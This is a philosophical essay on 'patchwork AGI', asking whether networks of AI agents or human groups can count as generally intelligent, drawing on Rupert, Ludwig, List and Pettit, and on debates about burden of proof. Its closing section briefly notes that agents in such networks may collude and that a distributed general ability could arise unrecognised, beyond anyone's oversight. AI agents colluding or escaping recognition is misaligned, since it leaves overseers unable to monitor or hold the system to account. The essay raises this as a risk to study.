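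This creates a dilemma for anyone who uses the historical cases to support patchwork AGI. If the agents in a network are as versatile as the clerks were, the comparison is fair, but each agent is already an AGI and the network isn't needed. If the agents are narrow, the network is needed, but the agents are too unlike the clerks for the comparison to support patchwork AGI.

Agents based on language models fall in between, which makes the dilemma less severe. They can attempt almost any task with words or code but are unreliable at many. Human organizations also consist of broad but fallible members who catch one another's mistakes, so history offers some support for a network of such agents, though much less for a network of document readers and search tools.

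A supporter could also argue from the brain instead of from history. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many simple agents that have no thoughts of their own. He wrote that if we explain the mind using parts that can already think, "we'll only have gone around in a circle." *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) quotes this passage while discussing groups of AI agents. If Minsky was right, general intelligence can't require generally intelligent parts, because if it did, no brain could have it.

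Minsky wrote that his simple agents produce intelligence when they join "in certain very special ways". He was explaining minds that already exist, so he could assume that the right arrangement had been found. His argument removes an objection in principle, but it gives no reason to think that AI agents buying and selling services in a market would find one of those special ways.

### Civilization and the word "artificial"

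If a network of agents counts as generally intelligent because of what it can do as a whole, so does human civilization, which can do every cognitive task that any person can do, since people are part of it. Judging groups by their performance therefore implies that general intelligence is very old.

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research goes further. He said in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, as Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports. His examples were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that people can't do alone. His standard for superintelligence is much lower than Bostrom's or that of Genewein and colleagues, and what he describes is closer to what other researchers call collective intelligence.

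Weyl also gave the example of Kaizen, a system of continual improvement that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so factories gave them selected information about the wider process and their own part in it. The workers then found ways to improve their own steps. Good organization made the factory better at solving problems, but the ideas still came from the workers, so Kaizen is limited as evidence about narrow agents in the same way as the East India Company.

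Civilization could arguably be called generally intelligent. If it is, only the word "artificial" keeps it from counting as an artificial general intelligence, and that word is too vague to exclude it. People created companies and governments, and lawyers have long called companies artificial persons. To exclude them, a definition has to say that "artificial" means machines do the cognitive work. It also has to specify how much of that work machines must do, because people and AI agents increasingly work on the same tasks.

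Weyl would probably resist any such separation. He argues that digital systems become less useful when engineers separate them from people, and that they become dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. This may be good advice about what to build, but someone who follows it could still want to know what the machines can do without people, if only to learn what would happen if the people left.

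### People inside the network

A network of a thousand AI agents and ten human experts might be able to do everything that AGI requires only because the experts supply the abilities that the agents lack. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial, since it may be easy to reach AGI or even ASI with a human in the loop.

They reply that it depends on what the people do. If the network hands out only narrow, highly specialized tasks or physical work, and alone sets the goals and coordinates the effort, they would still call it a patchwork AGI, though "in a weaker sense". A plausible case would be a network that ran a drug company and hired a chemist to carry out one experiment. The chemist needn't know what the experiment is for, and the network could hire a different chemist next time.

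But a narrow task can still contain the difficult part. A simple program could collect medical scans, send each one to a paid radiologist with the question "Is there a tumor?" and compile the answers. Each radiologist would have a narrow task and the program would do all the coordination, but only the radiologists would be able to recognize a tumor. Enough programs of this kind could cover many domains and produce something like Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Morris and colleagues classify as general but not AI. The size of a person's task is therefore a poor measure of how much ability the person contributes. A better measure would be which tasks the network could no longer do if the people left.

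The paper is also inconsistent about people's role in a patchwork. In the economic argument, Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI as an economy of agents in which people's main role is "orchestration and verification". But a network with human members meets even their weaker standard only if it coordinates itself, so an economy that people orchestrate would not qualify, whatever its results. Requiring the network to coordinate itself seems better, because a general intelligence should be able to choose goals and combine results.

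The DeepMind Institute essay is more permissive about human members. According to Neely, it holds that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a given role. Neely accepts this for the quality of the output but not for accountability, since a named person should still answer for the whole system. A second exception matters more for a definition. If a person fills a role, the work may be done just as well, but it is no longer evidence of what AI can do. A society of agents and people might deserve to be called generally intelligent, and might be the most useful thing to build, without being an AGI.

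### A claim about what would count

The corrected argument supports a narrower conclusion. If a network of AI agents can do most cognitive tasks to the required standard, organizes its own work and doesn't rely on people for the abilities in question, then someone with a purely functional definition can't deny that it is AGI merely because it has many parts.

Someone can support this conclusion and still believe that no such network exists. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future large-scale network of agents, not the present one. According to a Russian news report on their proposal, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), they acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI may still arrive as a single model.

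## The argument that only individual minds think

If intelligence requires a mind and groups don't have minds, then a network of agents isn't intelligent, whatever it does. The philosopher Robert Rupert thinks groups probably don't have minds. His argument in *Against Group Cognitive States* (Rupert, 2014) is about companies and flocks of birds, but it would apply to many other groups.

### Who hired Sally?

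It is normal to say "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system." Rupert asks whether the company itself has this intention, in addition to whatever its employees intend. He sets consciousness aside because hardly anyone has tried to show that a company feels anything, so if minds required consciousness, his case against group minds would be too easy. He focuses on cognitive states, such as beliefs and intentions, which he roughly defines as states that make a distinctive contribution to causing intelligent behavior.

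Rupert argues that we should believe in a group's cognitive states only if they help to explain something. Suppose Microsoft hires Sally. She gets an offer letter, an office key, and money from an account in Microsoft's name. These things happen because the members of the hiring committee voted for her, people in human resources talked to one another, and somebody sent the letter. Once we know what these people thought and did, we explain nothing more by adding that Microsoft itself intended to hire her.

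The general argument has two premises:

1. We should tentatively reject group cognitive states if nobody can show that they do distinctive work in causing and explaining things, and nothing else gives us a reason to believe in them.
2. Nobody can show this, and nothing else gives us a reason.

Rupert tentatively concludes that group cognitive states don't exist, because they seem to have no distinctive explanatory role. A company's intention may still be a convenient summary of what many employees are doing. The conclusion is tentative because Rupert regards the question as empirical. His earlier paper *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005) also allowed that group minds might turn out to be indispensable in the social sciences.

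Someone who argues that only individual minds think can accept that the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" may be true. Facts about employees might make it true without giving the company an intention of its own. Similarly, it may be true that the average American family has 3.14 members, although no family contains 0.14 of a person.

Sally's case is easy, but a company such as Microsoft might take ten years and thousands of people to develop an operating system, and nobody could list everything they thought. Statham (2012), in *Group Cognition & Explanatory Simplicity*, denies that explanations in terms of individuals are simpler than those in terms of groups, however one understands simplicity. An explanation that mentions only Microsoft's intention is shorter. But Rupert's opponents also believe in the thousands of employees and their thoughts, so they are adding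 the company's intention to what already has to be counted.

### Why not stop at neurons?

Goldstone and Gureckis (2009), in *Collective Behavior*, point out that individuals have parts too. Neurons ultimately produce all human behavior, but cognitive scientists don't conclude that they must explain everything in terms of neurons. This suggests an objection to Rupert. A complete neural explanation of why Sally accepted the job is presumably possible. If a complete explanation in terms of employees makes Microsoft's intention redundant, then a complete explanation in terms of neurons also makes Sally's wish for the job redundant. Sally obviously has wishes, so something must be wrong with Rupert's argument.

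Rupert's first reply is that we have independent evidence of our own cognition, because each of us can tell that we have thoughts. People are often wrong about why they did something, but that doesn't show that they might be wrong about having thoughts at all. Some psychologists hold that we know even our own beliefs and desires only through a theory about how people work. Rupert answers that this theory predicts what people do so well that its success is evidence that the beliefs and desires exist.

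This reply protects Sally, but it helps less with birds, which can't tell us about their thoughts even though Rupert also attributes perception and representation to them. And if successful prediction is evidence of cognition, there is some evidence that companies have it too, because competitors predict what a company will do by considering what it wants and knows. Rupert could say that the employees' thoughts explain why these predictions succeed, but his opponents could then say that Sally's neurons explain why predictions about her succeed.

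The argument therefore depends heavily on the second reply, which distinguishes two kinds of elimination. Explaining Sally's wish in terms of neurons replaces psychology with biology. Rupert thinks psychology is justified because it describes patterns that biology can't describe neatly. Many creatures with very different nervous systems might want the same thing and act accordingly, but a list of what their neurons did would show no neat pattern. By contrast, explaining Microsoft's intention in terms of its employees' intentions stays within psychology. We already accept that intentions exist, so we only have to decide how many to accept.

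This does invalidate the comparison between employees and neurons. But something can have a property even if its parts have the same property and fully explain what it does. A cluster of computers, for example, is itself a computer because of how it works, whether or not it causes anything that the separate machines don't.

Rupert considers whether groups could have cognitive states in the way that a rigid body has a mass, and argues that typical groups don't have the right structure. A rigid body has a mass because its parts do, and physicists would say that it has one even if philosophers decided that only the masses of the parts had any effects. Groups might likewise have cognitive states, because the best theory of cognition attributes them to anything with a certain structure. But it is hard to find anything in typical groups that works like human short-term memory. Groups also act differently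 from individuals. When someone flips a light switch to warn the police, the chain of actions ends in an arm movement controlled by a fairly independent motor routine. When a company acts, the chain ends in the actions of people, who are thinkers themselves.

That claim is reasonable for Microsoft, but the argument now depends on how companies differ from people as well as on whether companies' intentions are redundant. It might not apply to a group that worked more like a person.

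According to Rupert, the philosopher Bryce Huebner raises a subtler objection, that parts of a person's cognitive system carry some of the same information as the person's own beliefs. When Sally sees a chair, for example, her visual system might represent the chair, and Sally also believes that it is there. Both states belong to psychology, so Rupert's second reply doesn't protect Sally's belief. Rupert accepts this. He thinks a person's cognition is just the activity of the mechanisms inside the person, with no separate beliefs on top. This is consistent, but it raises the question of why a group's cognition couldn't be just the activity of its members. Rupert answers that Sally's mechanisms form a lasting, integrated system, whereas it is an open question whether any group's members do.

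### Segregation and feeding fish

Goldstone and Gureckis also argue that researchers need concepts that apply only to groups. They cite a 1971 simulation by Thomas Schelling in which dimes and pennies represent two kinds of people. A coin moves if too few of its neighbors are the same kind, for example fewer than 30%. Coins stay put in quite mixed neighborhoods, but they soon end up sharply segregated. Stating this result requires describing the whole group, since no single coin is segregated.

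Rupert can accept this, because segregation isn't a thought. He denies only that groups have cognitive states, and says he hasn't tried to show that their other states have no effects. An objection to his view needs a case in which the group does something that looks intelligent.

Goldstone and Gureckis suggest foraging as an example of a group solving a problem. In one experiment, researchers fed larvae to cichlid fish at the two ends of a tank, with up to five times as much food at one end. The fish quickly divided themselves between the ends in roughly the same ratio as the food. One fish can't do this because it can only be in one place at a time, so Goldstone and Gureckis say that it is "no metaphor" to credit the group with solving the problem.

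Rupert answers with the example of the great tit, a small bird. If a great tit has found 80% of its food at one site, it makes about 80% of its visits there. If someone releases a hundred such birds, about 80 will be at that site at any time. Each bird follows its own strategy, and adding up their individual behavior explains the flock's behavior.

This explanation doesn't quite fit the cichlids. They had divided themselves up before many of them had caught a single larva, and before most had caught any at both ends, so they can't all have been relying on what they had found themselves. Perhaps they watched where the food landed, or avoided the crowded end. The group's behavior would then depend on how the fish affected one another, and not just on the sum of their independent choices. But individual fish would still be doing the watching and avoiding, so the cichlids are a problem for Rupert's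 simple sum, but not for his view that only individuals think.

### Paths across a lawn

Theiner and colleagues argue that some groups have particular abilities that psychologists already study in individuals, such as memory and problem solving. In this way they try to establish group cognition without first settling what cognition is. They rely partly on a principle of social parity, which Kirk Ludwig (2015) examines in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* Roughly, when a group tackles a task by a process that we would call cognitive if it happened inside someone's head, the group is performing that cognitive process.

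One of their examples is the paths that people make by walking across the grass between university buildings. Suppose three buildings stand at the corners of a triangle, each 100 meters from the other two. Straight paths between them would total 300 meters. Paths that met in the middle would total only about 173 meters, but each walk would be about 115 meters instead of 100. The shortest network that connects all the destinations is called a Minimal Steiner Tree, and it is very hard to calculate when there are many destinations.

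People walking across grass want a route that is both short and easy, and grass is easier to cross where others have trodden it down. Each walker therefore makes the existing trail a little more attractive to the next, without calculating anything. Indiana University's *Making the Path of Least Resistance* describes an experiment that reproduced this in a virtual world, where stepping on a spot made it easier for others to step there. *Group path formation* (Goldstone, Jones and Roberts, 2006) compared the resulting trails with Minimal Steiner Trees, the shortest networks that connect a set of points, and found that the groups' trails lay between these networks and straight lines. In simulations that Goldstone and Gureckis describe, walkers came closest to the shortest network when they could see trails from far away and the trails faded quickly. When trails didn't fade, walkers kept using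 the straight paths that the first walkers had made.

Theiner and colleagues conclude that the group solves a problem even if nobody in it knows the problem exists. In their second example, people do know the problem. Each person in a network has to choose a color that none of their neighbors has. Groups usually succeeded, and were faster when people could see only their immediate neighbors' choices. If the group's ability depended in a simple way on its members' abilities, giving them more information should have helped.

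Ludwig denies that the walkers solve anything. In the ordinary sense, solving a problem requires recognizing it as a problem and trying to solve it. Any paths the walkers made would suit some purpose, so if that were enough, they would have solved a problem whatever they did. Ludwig compares this with someone who trips over a treasure chest on a walk. The treasure may pay off the mortgage, but the person wasn't solving the problem of how to pay it. If the university's planners encourage an efficient network by controlling how quickly the trails fade, the planners have solved the problem.

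### What "we solved it" means

The color groups really do solve a problem, since their members are trying to. Ludwig argues that this still doesn't reveal a group mind, because of what sentences about groups mean. "We lifted a piano" can mean that each of us lifted a piano separately, or that we lifted one together. He represents the two meanings like this, slightly simplified:

$$\text{Separately: } \forall x\,\exists e\,\big(\mathrm{Agent}(e,x) \wedge \mathrm{Lifting}(e,\text{a piano})\big)$$

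$$\text{Together: } \exists e\,\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Agent}(e,x) \wedge \mathrm{Lifting}(e,\text{a piano})\big)$$

Here x stands for any one of us, and e is an event in which a piano goes up. The first line means that for each of us there is such an event that he or she helped bring about. The second means that there is one such event that all of us helped bring about. The lines differ only in the order of "for each" (∀) and "there is" (∃). The only agents in either line are the members, so the sentence can be true without any further agent who lifts the piano.

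"We solved the crossword" doesn't imply that the group is itself a thinker, even if nobody could have solved it alone. Ludwig imagines three people who each spend a lifetime on a problem, each starting where the last one stopped. Together they solve it, but they never exist at the same time, so it would be strange to call them a single thinker.

Ludwig also objects to social parity. "The same process" might mean only that the group gets the same inputs as a person and produces the same outputs. He thinks the principle is false on that reading, because what happens between input and output matters to whether something is thinking. The phrase might instead mean that the group goes through the same internal steps. But then we have to know already whether those steps are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head doesn't help us find out.

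I think Ludwig is right that it takes a further argument to get from "the group solved it" to "the group thinks". But he doesn't claim to have shown that group minds are impossible, and he accepts that a system made up of several thinkers could in principle be a thinker itself. He is too dismissive when he calls the remaining sense of group cognition "trivial and uninteresting". It is interesting that people color a network faster when they see less of it, and someone who designs teams would want to know why, whether or not the team has a mind.

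### Three judges and a contract

Christian List and Philip Pettit make a different case, based on how groups reach decisions. As Rupert (2019) explains in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, they call something an agent if it represents the world, has goals, and can combine the two to act on its surroundings. A group agent is a group organized to do this. Their best-known argument starts from the discursive dilemma.

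Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages. By law, the defendant must pay if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority's answers contradict one another: by two votes to one, the court would find that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant owes nothing. To answer all three questions consistently, the court has to go against the majority on at least one. It can accept the majority's view of the contract and the breach, and order a payment that two judges think is wrong. Or it can refuse the payment, and reject the majority's view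 of the contract or the breach. It could also leave one question unanswered, but a court often has to give both a verdict and its reasons.

A court can even order a payment that none of its judges thinks is due. Suppose the law sets three conditions for payment, and each of three judges thinks a different one is unmet. Each condition still has a majority of two to one, so a court that votes on the conditions separately will order the payment.

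So the court's verdict can differ from what most, or even all, of its members believe. And no one can work it out from the judges' views on payment alone. Suppose Judge C came to agree with Judge B that the contract was valid but the defendant didn't break it. Judge C would still vote against payment, so the judges would still oppose it two to one. But a court that votes on the conditions would now reject the claim, because only Judge A would think the defendant broke the contract.

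List and Pettit think the link between a group's attitudes and its members' attitudes can be so complicated that we have little chance of dealing with the group unless we treat it as an agent. Rupert finds this puzzling, because their own procedures make the link fairly clear. Anyone who knows the rule and how each judge votes on the two conditions can work out the verdict, and a lobbyist who knows the rule can work out whom to persuade. Judge B can also believe that no payment is due and that the court should stick to its rule. If we include beliefs about following the rule, the judges' own states explain the verdict.

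The dilemma proves that a group can't always follow its majority and stay consistent, but not that the group has beliefs. A few lines of computer code could apply the court's rule to the three votes without believing anything about the contract. A better argument for a group agent would need the court to remember its earlier rulings, notice when a new one conflicted with them, and change its position for good reasons.

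Szanto (2014) sets a similar requirement in *How to Share a Mind*. On this account, a group has a mind if it has beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent, and judges and revises them from a single rational point of view. It doesn't need to be conscious, a view Szanto calls the "zombie conception" of group minds. A well-run court or company might qualify, but the people crossing the lawn would not. Rupert could still ask what the group's point of view explains that its members' views don't.

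List also argues from social science. Some of the best theories of how companies behave in markets treat them as agents with beliefs and desires. If we generally accept that the things in our best theories exist, we should accept group agents too, at least for now. Rupert replies that the same word can refer to different kinds of things, as "jade" refers to two different minerals. A company may choose consistently between options, as a person does when managing household finances. But a person's beliefs also interact with perception, fear, memory and dreams, and very little of this has a counterpart in a company. This is a good objection to the claim that companies have beliefs like ours. It is weaker against the claim that they have only a different kind of cognition, which Rupert takes seriously but thinks unlikely.

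### What this means for AGI

Rupert and Ludwig can both accept that groups perform well, and Ludwig readily accepts that some groups solve problems their members couldn't solve alone. Both could also accept that a network of AI agents gets good results, but they would object to the claim that it thinks merely because it gets them.

These arguments matter most for psychological definitions, such as Searle's "strong AI", which requires a real mind, or the early description of AGI as having some self-understanding. If groups have no cognitive states, they can't meet such a definition, however much they can do. Ludwig's objection to judging only by inputs and outputs doesn't apply to functional definitions, because someone who uses "AGI" for a level of performance isn't offering a theory of thinking.

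Rupert does address performance later, in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, where he argues that intelligence requires flexibility and that many groups do only one thing. The US Supreme Court only decides cases and a basketball team only plays basketball, but a judge can also tell a joke or study for a medical exam. A person is more flexible than any specialized part of the brain, but a group is almost always less flexible than its members. If this were true of all groups, a network of narrow agents would be even narrower than its members, and patchwork AGI would be impossible.

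But the pattern probably has more to do with people than with groups, since people are extremely flexible and groups often give them narrow jobs. A team of specialized AI systems with a good router can do more kinds of task than any of its members. Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The multiple, interacting levels of cognitive systems (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, also deny that clever members make group cognition unnecessary, since clever people can make up a clever group.

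Rupert's original argument becomes less certain when a group's members are AI agents. Suppose a company replaces its hiring staff with them. One agent reads the applications, another compares the candidates, and a third sends Sally her offer. If each agent has beliefs and intentions, the argument works as it did for Microsoft, because the agents' own states explain why Sally got the job.

If the agents have no cognitive states, however, we can only explain the offer by describing what their software did. Replacing the network's intention with its software is then like replacing Sally's wish with her neurons. Both abandon psychological explanation, so Rupert's second reply no longer applies. His first reply doesn't settle the matter either. Sally knows that she has thoughts, but we can't know this about an AI agent or a network of them in the same way, and an agent's claim to have beliefs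 may just repeat how people talk.

The less reason we have to think that individual AI agents have minds, the less Rupert's argument from redundancy counts against a mind belonging to the whole network. Mindless neurons form a mind together, so a skeptic who thinks that AI agents are mindless needs some other reason to deny that they could do the same.

That doesn't show that any network has a mind. Anyone who claims one does would still have to find patterns in its behavior that we can describe well in terms of beliefs and goals but not in terms of software. Rupert would also require a lasting system whose parts work together in many different combinations to produce many kinds of intelligent behavior. Most companies probably fail this test, but it doesn't require the parts to be inside one body. Rupert allows that an automated factory might carry out a company's actions much as a human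 body carries out a person's.

To apply the argument to AI, we also have to decide what counts as an individual. This is usually obvious for people, but when there are a thousand copies of one model, the individual could be the model, each copy, or each agent together with its tools and memory, and we can't determine which from Rupert's argument.

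## Who bears the burden of proof

Neither side has settled whether groups have thoughts of their own or whether a network of narrow AI agents can do what a person can. When arguments don't settle a question, people often ask who bears the burden of proof. The side that bears it must give reasons for its view, or the other side's view stands. Some supporters of counting groups place this burden on their opponents. They argue that a general intelligence contained in one mind has never clearly existed, because people have always relied on institutions, tools and one another, so anyone who wants to reserve the term for single minds has to justify doing so.

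This argument depends on three claims: that no single mind has clearly been generally intelligent, that people who oppose counting groups therefore have the burden of proof, and that groups qualify if those people fail to meet it.

### Has any single mind been generally intelligent?

Who bears the burden of proof depends partly on what "general" means. Nobody has ever been able to do almost every cognitive task as well as an expert, so requiring that would be a strange interpretation of "human-level". Hendrycks and colleagues require only the versatility of a well-educated adult, which many millions of people have.

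It also depends on what "single" means. A person may need other people's help to acquire an ability and then have it on her own. A child who grew up without other people wouldn't learn a language, let alone algebra. But suppose the plotter from a ship's navigation team is shipwrecked alone on an island. She can still find water, build a shelter, keep count of the days and work out when the tide will uncover the rocks. Her teachers made this possible but aren't doing any of it, whereas on the ship's bridge the bearing takers do part of the work while she plots.

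If relying on other people's earlier work disqualified individuals, it would disqualify groups too. A ship's crew uses charts that other people drew, and companies hire people educated at schools. Supporters of counting groups also cite the East India Company, but anyone who accepts that its clerks were generally intelligent can't also say that no individual ever has been.

Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't shift the burden of proof. It would only mean that nothing meets the narrower definition yet, which is normal for a term that describes something people hope to build. It also wouldn't show that groups are generally intelligent, since perhaps nothing is.

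Saying that opponents "restrict" general intelligence also assumes that the term already covers groups, which is the point in dispute. Opponents could just as well say that the term covers only single systems and that supporters want to extend it.

### Burdens of proof outside court

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the courts. James Cargile's *On the Burden of Proof* (1997) explains that a judge would accept some claims as true and decide who had to prove the others. Nobody has that authority in a dispute about AGI.

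The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore thought that burdens of proof work in ordinary life much as they do in law. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses his example of a property owner seeking an investor, while a rival advises against the investment. The investor will pay only if convinced that the property is profitable. If he remains in doubt, he keeps his money, and the rival gets his way without proving anything. Wigmore calls the owner's burden "the risk of nonpersuasion".

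The example works because the money stays where it is if doubt remains. A reader who can't decide whether a network of agents is an AGI doesn't have to do anything, so doubt doesn't favor either side. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that scholars had too hastily applied the legal idea to everyday argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* replies that the two settings share enough structure for the law to be a useful model. That may be true of the investor, but it is less convincing for a discussion that needn't end in a decision.

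The same paper describes a pattern that Richard Gaskins finds in much public argument: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". A court can sometimes reason like this because it has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. Elsewhere the inference usually fails. Suppose a careful observer thinks it 60% likely that a certain network can do most cognitive tasks. If proof requires 90% confidence, neither supporters nor opponents have proved their case, and the observer should continue to think it 60% likely.

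Even in court, failing to prove something doesn't show that it is false. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) describes the case of Chris Fowlie, a New Zealand campaigner for marijuana law reform. Police found marijuana in his pocket, but the judge dismissed the charge because the search had been unreasonable, without concluding that he had no marijuana. The court cared about protecting people from such searches as well as about what Fowlie had done.

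Dare and Kingsbury conclude that when an inquiry aims mainly at truth, the burden of proof rarely falls more heavily on one side, and everyone has to give reasons. One of their examples is the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, doctors blamed excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence for bacteria in 1983 and ran a controlled trial in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the medical profession had placed too heavy a burden on the new theory by treating the old one as the default.

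An uneven burden of proof can be justified as an exception where it helps people find the truth. Taxpayers, for example, have to prove their income because they have the records. By the same reasoning, a company that claims its network of agents is an AGI should have to produce the evidence, since it has the logs and knows how much its staff helped. But this reasoning applies equally to a company that makes the claim about a single model.

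Most people would still expect someone who makes a surprising claim to defend it first. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, explain this by distinguishing the duty to have evidence from the duty to present it. If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody will ask you why, but someone who denies it will have to explain. You both need evidence, but everyone already knows yours. Aijaz and colleagues argue that when truth is the only aim, the duty to have evidence always falls equally on both sides, because whatever makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount. The duty to present evidence can fall more heavily on one side, since this often makes a discussion more efficient. So someone who calls a network of agents an AGI may have to present their evidence first, but doesn't need stronger evidence than an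 opponent.

Michael Rescorla's *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009) defends a broadly egalitarian view, on which every assertion needs a defense if someone challenges it. That would include "only single minds can be generally intelligent", "groups can be generally intelligent" and "you have the burden of proof". Other philosophers believe that certain assertions need no defense until the challenger gives a reason to doubt them, but they wouldn't necessarily disagree about these cases. Typical candidates for this exemption are "I feel happy" and "the sky is blue by day", which are more obvious than any definition of AGI.

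### Reports, discoveries and proposals

The sentence "only a single system can be an AGI" may be a report of how people use the term, a claim about what groups are like, or a proposal to use the term this way. Different reasons would support each one.

If a definition is meant to report what a term means, the evidence for it is how people use the term. Journalists and companies usually mean a single model or product when they say "AGI", but the leading published definitions don't explicitly exclude groups, and people speak naturally of intelligent teams. This evidence somewhat favors the narrower meaning, but it doesn't make the broader one a mistake.

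The way we talk about groups can't show whether they have minds. Rupert says that our habit of attributing intentions to companies is only "a provocative point of departure" for that question. Settling it requires evidence about groups, and perhaps also parsimony, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need. Rupert's case against group cognitive states relies on parsimony. If a theory that explains the same facts with fewer assumptions is better, parsimony is one reason to favor his view. He then doesn't need to put the burden of proof on his opponents, though appealing to parsimony may look like a way of doing so.

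A proposal to define a term should be judged by whether adopting it would be useful, since it is neither true nor false. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how to judge such proposals in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one "explication". The new concept should be exact, fruitful, similar enough to the old one to do its job, and as simple as the other requirements allow. A fruitful concept lets people make many general statements about the things it covers.

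Carnap's example is the word "fish", which once covered whales and other animals that live in water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept, limited to cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life, because the animals it covers have much more in common. This didn't mean that earlier speakers had been wrong about what the word meant, and a sailor couldn't have refuted the zoologists by pointing out that everyone called whales fish.

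The same test applies to AGI. If an AGI is a single model, a company can copy it to another data center and expect it to have the same abilities there. The abilities of a network of agents that buy and sell services depend on which agents are available that week. A definition that covers both therefore loses some useful predictions about copying and moving an AGI. But an economist who wants to know which jobs machines can do may prefer the broader definition, because the model and the network could both do the work. Each definition suits different purposes, so each side has to argue for its own.

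One might object that this makes the dispute merely verbal. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed testing for this by having the two sides stop using the disputed word and seeing whether they still disagree. Suppose two people discuss a network of agents without saying "AGI" or "intelligent". They might agree about everything the network can do, what each agent can do alone and how much human help the network needs. If they have nothing left to argue about, the dispute was verbal. But they might still disagree about whether the network will fail at unfamiliar tasks or whether it has goals of its own. A definition won't settle those disagreements, because they are about the network itself.

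Even a dispute about a word can be worth having. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argued in 2013 that people who mean different things by a word may be disagreeing about how to use it. In one of their examples, people argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides know how fast he ran, but they disagree about whether a horse deserves a title that brings a certain kind of admiration. The label "AGI" brings attention and money, so people have good reason to argue about what deserves it.

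### Four rules for assigning the burden

Someone who still wants one side to have the burden of proof needs a rule for choosing it. Four common rules give different answers for AGI:

| Who has the burden? | Result for AGI |
|---|---|
| Whoever departs from ordinary usage | Those who would include groups |
| Whoever claims that more things exist | Those who believe in group minds, but not those who only use a functional definition |
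| Whoever draws a restriction | Those who would exclude groups |
| Whoever's mistake would cost more | Either side, depending on how people use the definition |

The usage rule makes sense for definitions that report how a word is used, because if nearly everyone uses a word in one way, that is very good evidence of what it means. For definitions that propose how a word should be used, the rule only gives a reason to avoid unnecessary confusion. Always following it would have prevented people from reclassifying whales as mammals.

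The rule about existence has a long history. In a dialogue by the 18th-century philosopher George Berkeley, which Dare and Kingsbury quote, Hylas says he will go on believing in matter until someone gives him a good reason not to. Philonous replies that the proof "should lie on him who has the affirmative". This rule would put the burden on anyone who claims that a company or a network has a mind. It doesn't clearly apply to a functional definition, because two people can agree on which agents exist and what they do together, and still disagree about whether to call them an AGI.

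Supporters of counting groups need the restriction rule. It resembles a principle of the philosopher Bill Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote: a theorist who says that something is impossible, when it isn't obviously impossible, owes us an argument. It seems fair to apply this principle to someone who says that no network could ever do what a person can, but not to someone who only proposes to call such a network by another name, since that person isn't saying that it is impossible.

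Every definition of general intelligence excludes something. Most people who would include groups would still exclude an app store, or a network whose human members do all the difficult work. If anyone who excludes something has to justify it, both sides bear a burden of proof.

In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) considers rules that assign the burden according to a claim's form, how strongly people believe it, or its consequences, and argues that none of them helps. His criticism applies to the rules about existence and restriction, which depend on a claim's form and can put the burden on opposite sides. It also applies to the rule about costs, which depends on consequences. He seems right that consequences can't settle what is true, but they may still help someone decide what to do, as long as the decision doesn't depend on having the correct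 definition of AGI.

### Which mistake would cost more?

Dare and Kingsbury give the example of a man who offers a handyman his ladder to clean a gutter. If nobody knows whether the ladder is safe, the handyman shouldn't climb it, because a fall would be much worse than leaving the gutter dirty. The man who says it is safe therefore has the burden of proof. But Aijaz and colleagues point out that the handyman can stay off the ladder while remaining undecided about whether it is safe.

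The same reasoning applies to a regulator who has to decide whether to treat a network of agents as if it had general ability, for instance by testing it as a whole. Let *p* be the probability that it has this ability, *M* the cost of missing it if it does, and *F* the cost of a false alarm if it doesn't. The expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*, and the expected cost of taking precautions is (1 − *p*)*F*. The regulator should take precautions if the first is greater than the second, which is the case when

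$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If missing the ability would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act whenever the probability that the ability exists is above 10%. If a false alarm would be nine times as bad as missing the ability, the regulator should act only when that probability is above 90%. With the same evidence and a probability of 30%, the regulator should take precautions in the first case but not in the second.

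Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI "may not get immediately recognised". A developer who deliberately built such a system could add safeguards along the way, but if it arose from agents that many companies had released separately, it might belong to nobody in particular. It might also develop gradually, without a clear moment of arrival.

Testing each agent separately could miss both that general ability and how the agents behave as a group. Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may collude or fail to coordinate, and that it is hard to establish who is accountable when many agents contribute to a result.

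The opposite mistake is to announce an AGI that doesn't exist. A broad definition makes this easier, since a company could add up the abilities of several products that have never worked together, or leave out how much its staff helped. Investors might then pay for something they weren't getting, and governments might rush to respond. After several such announcements, people might ignore a true one.

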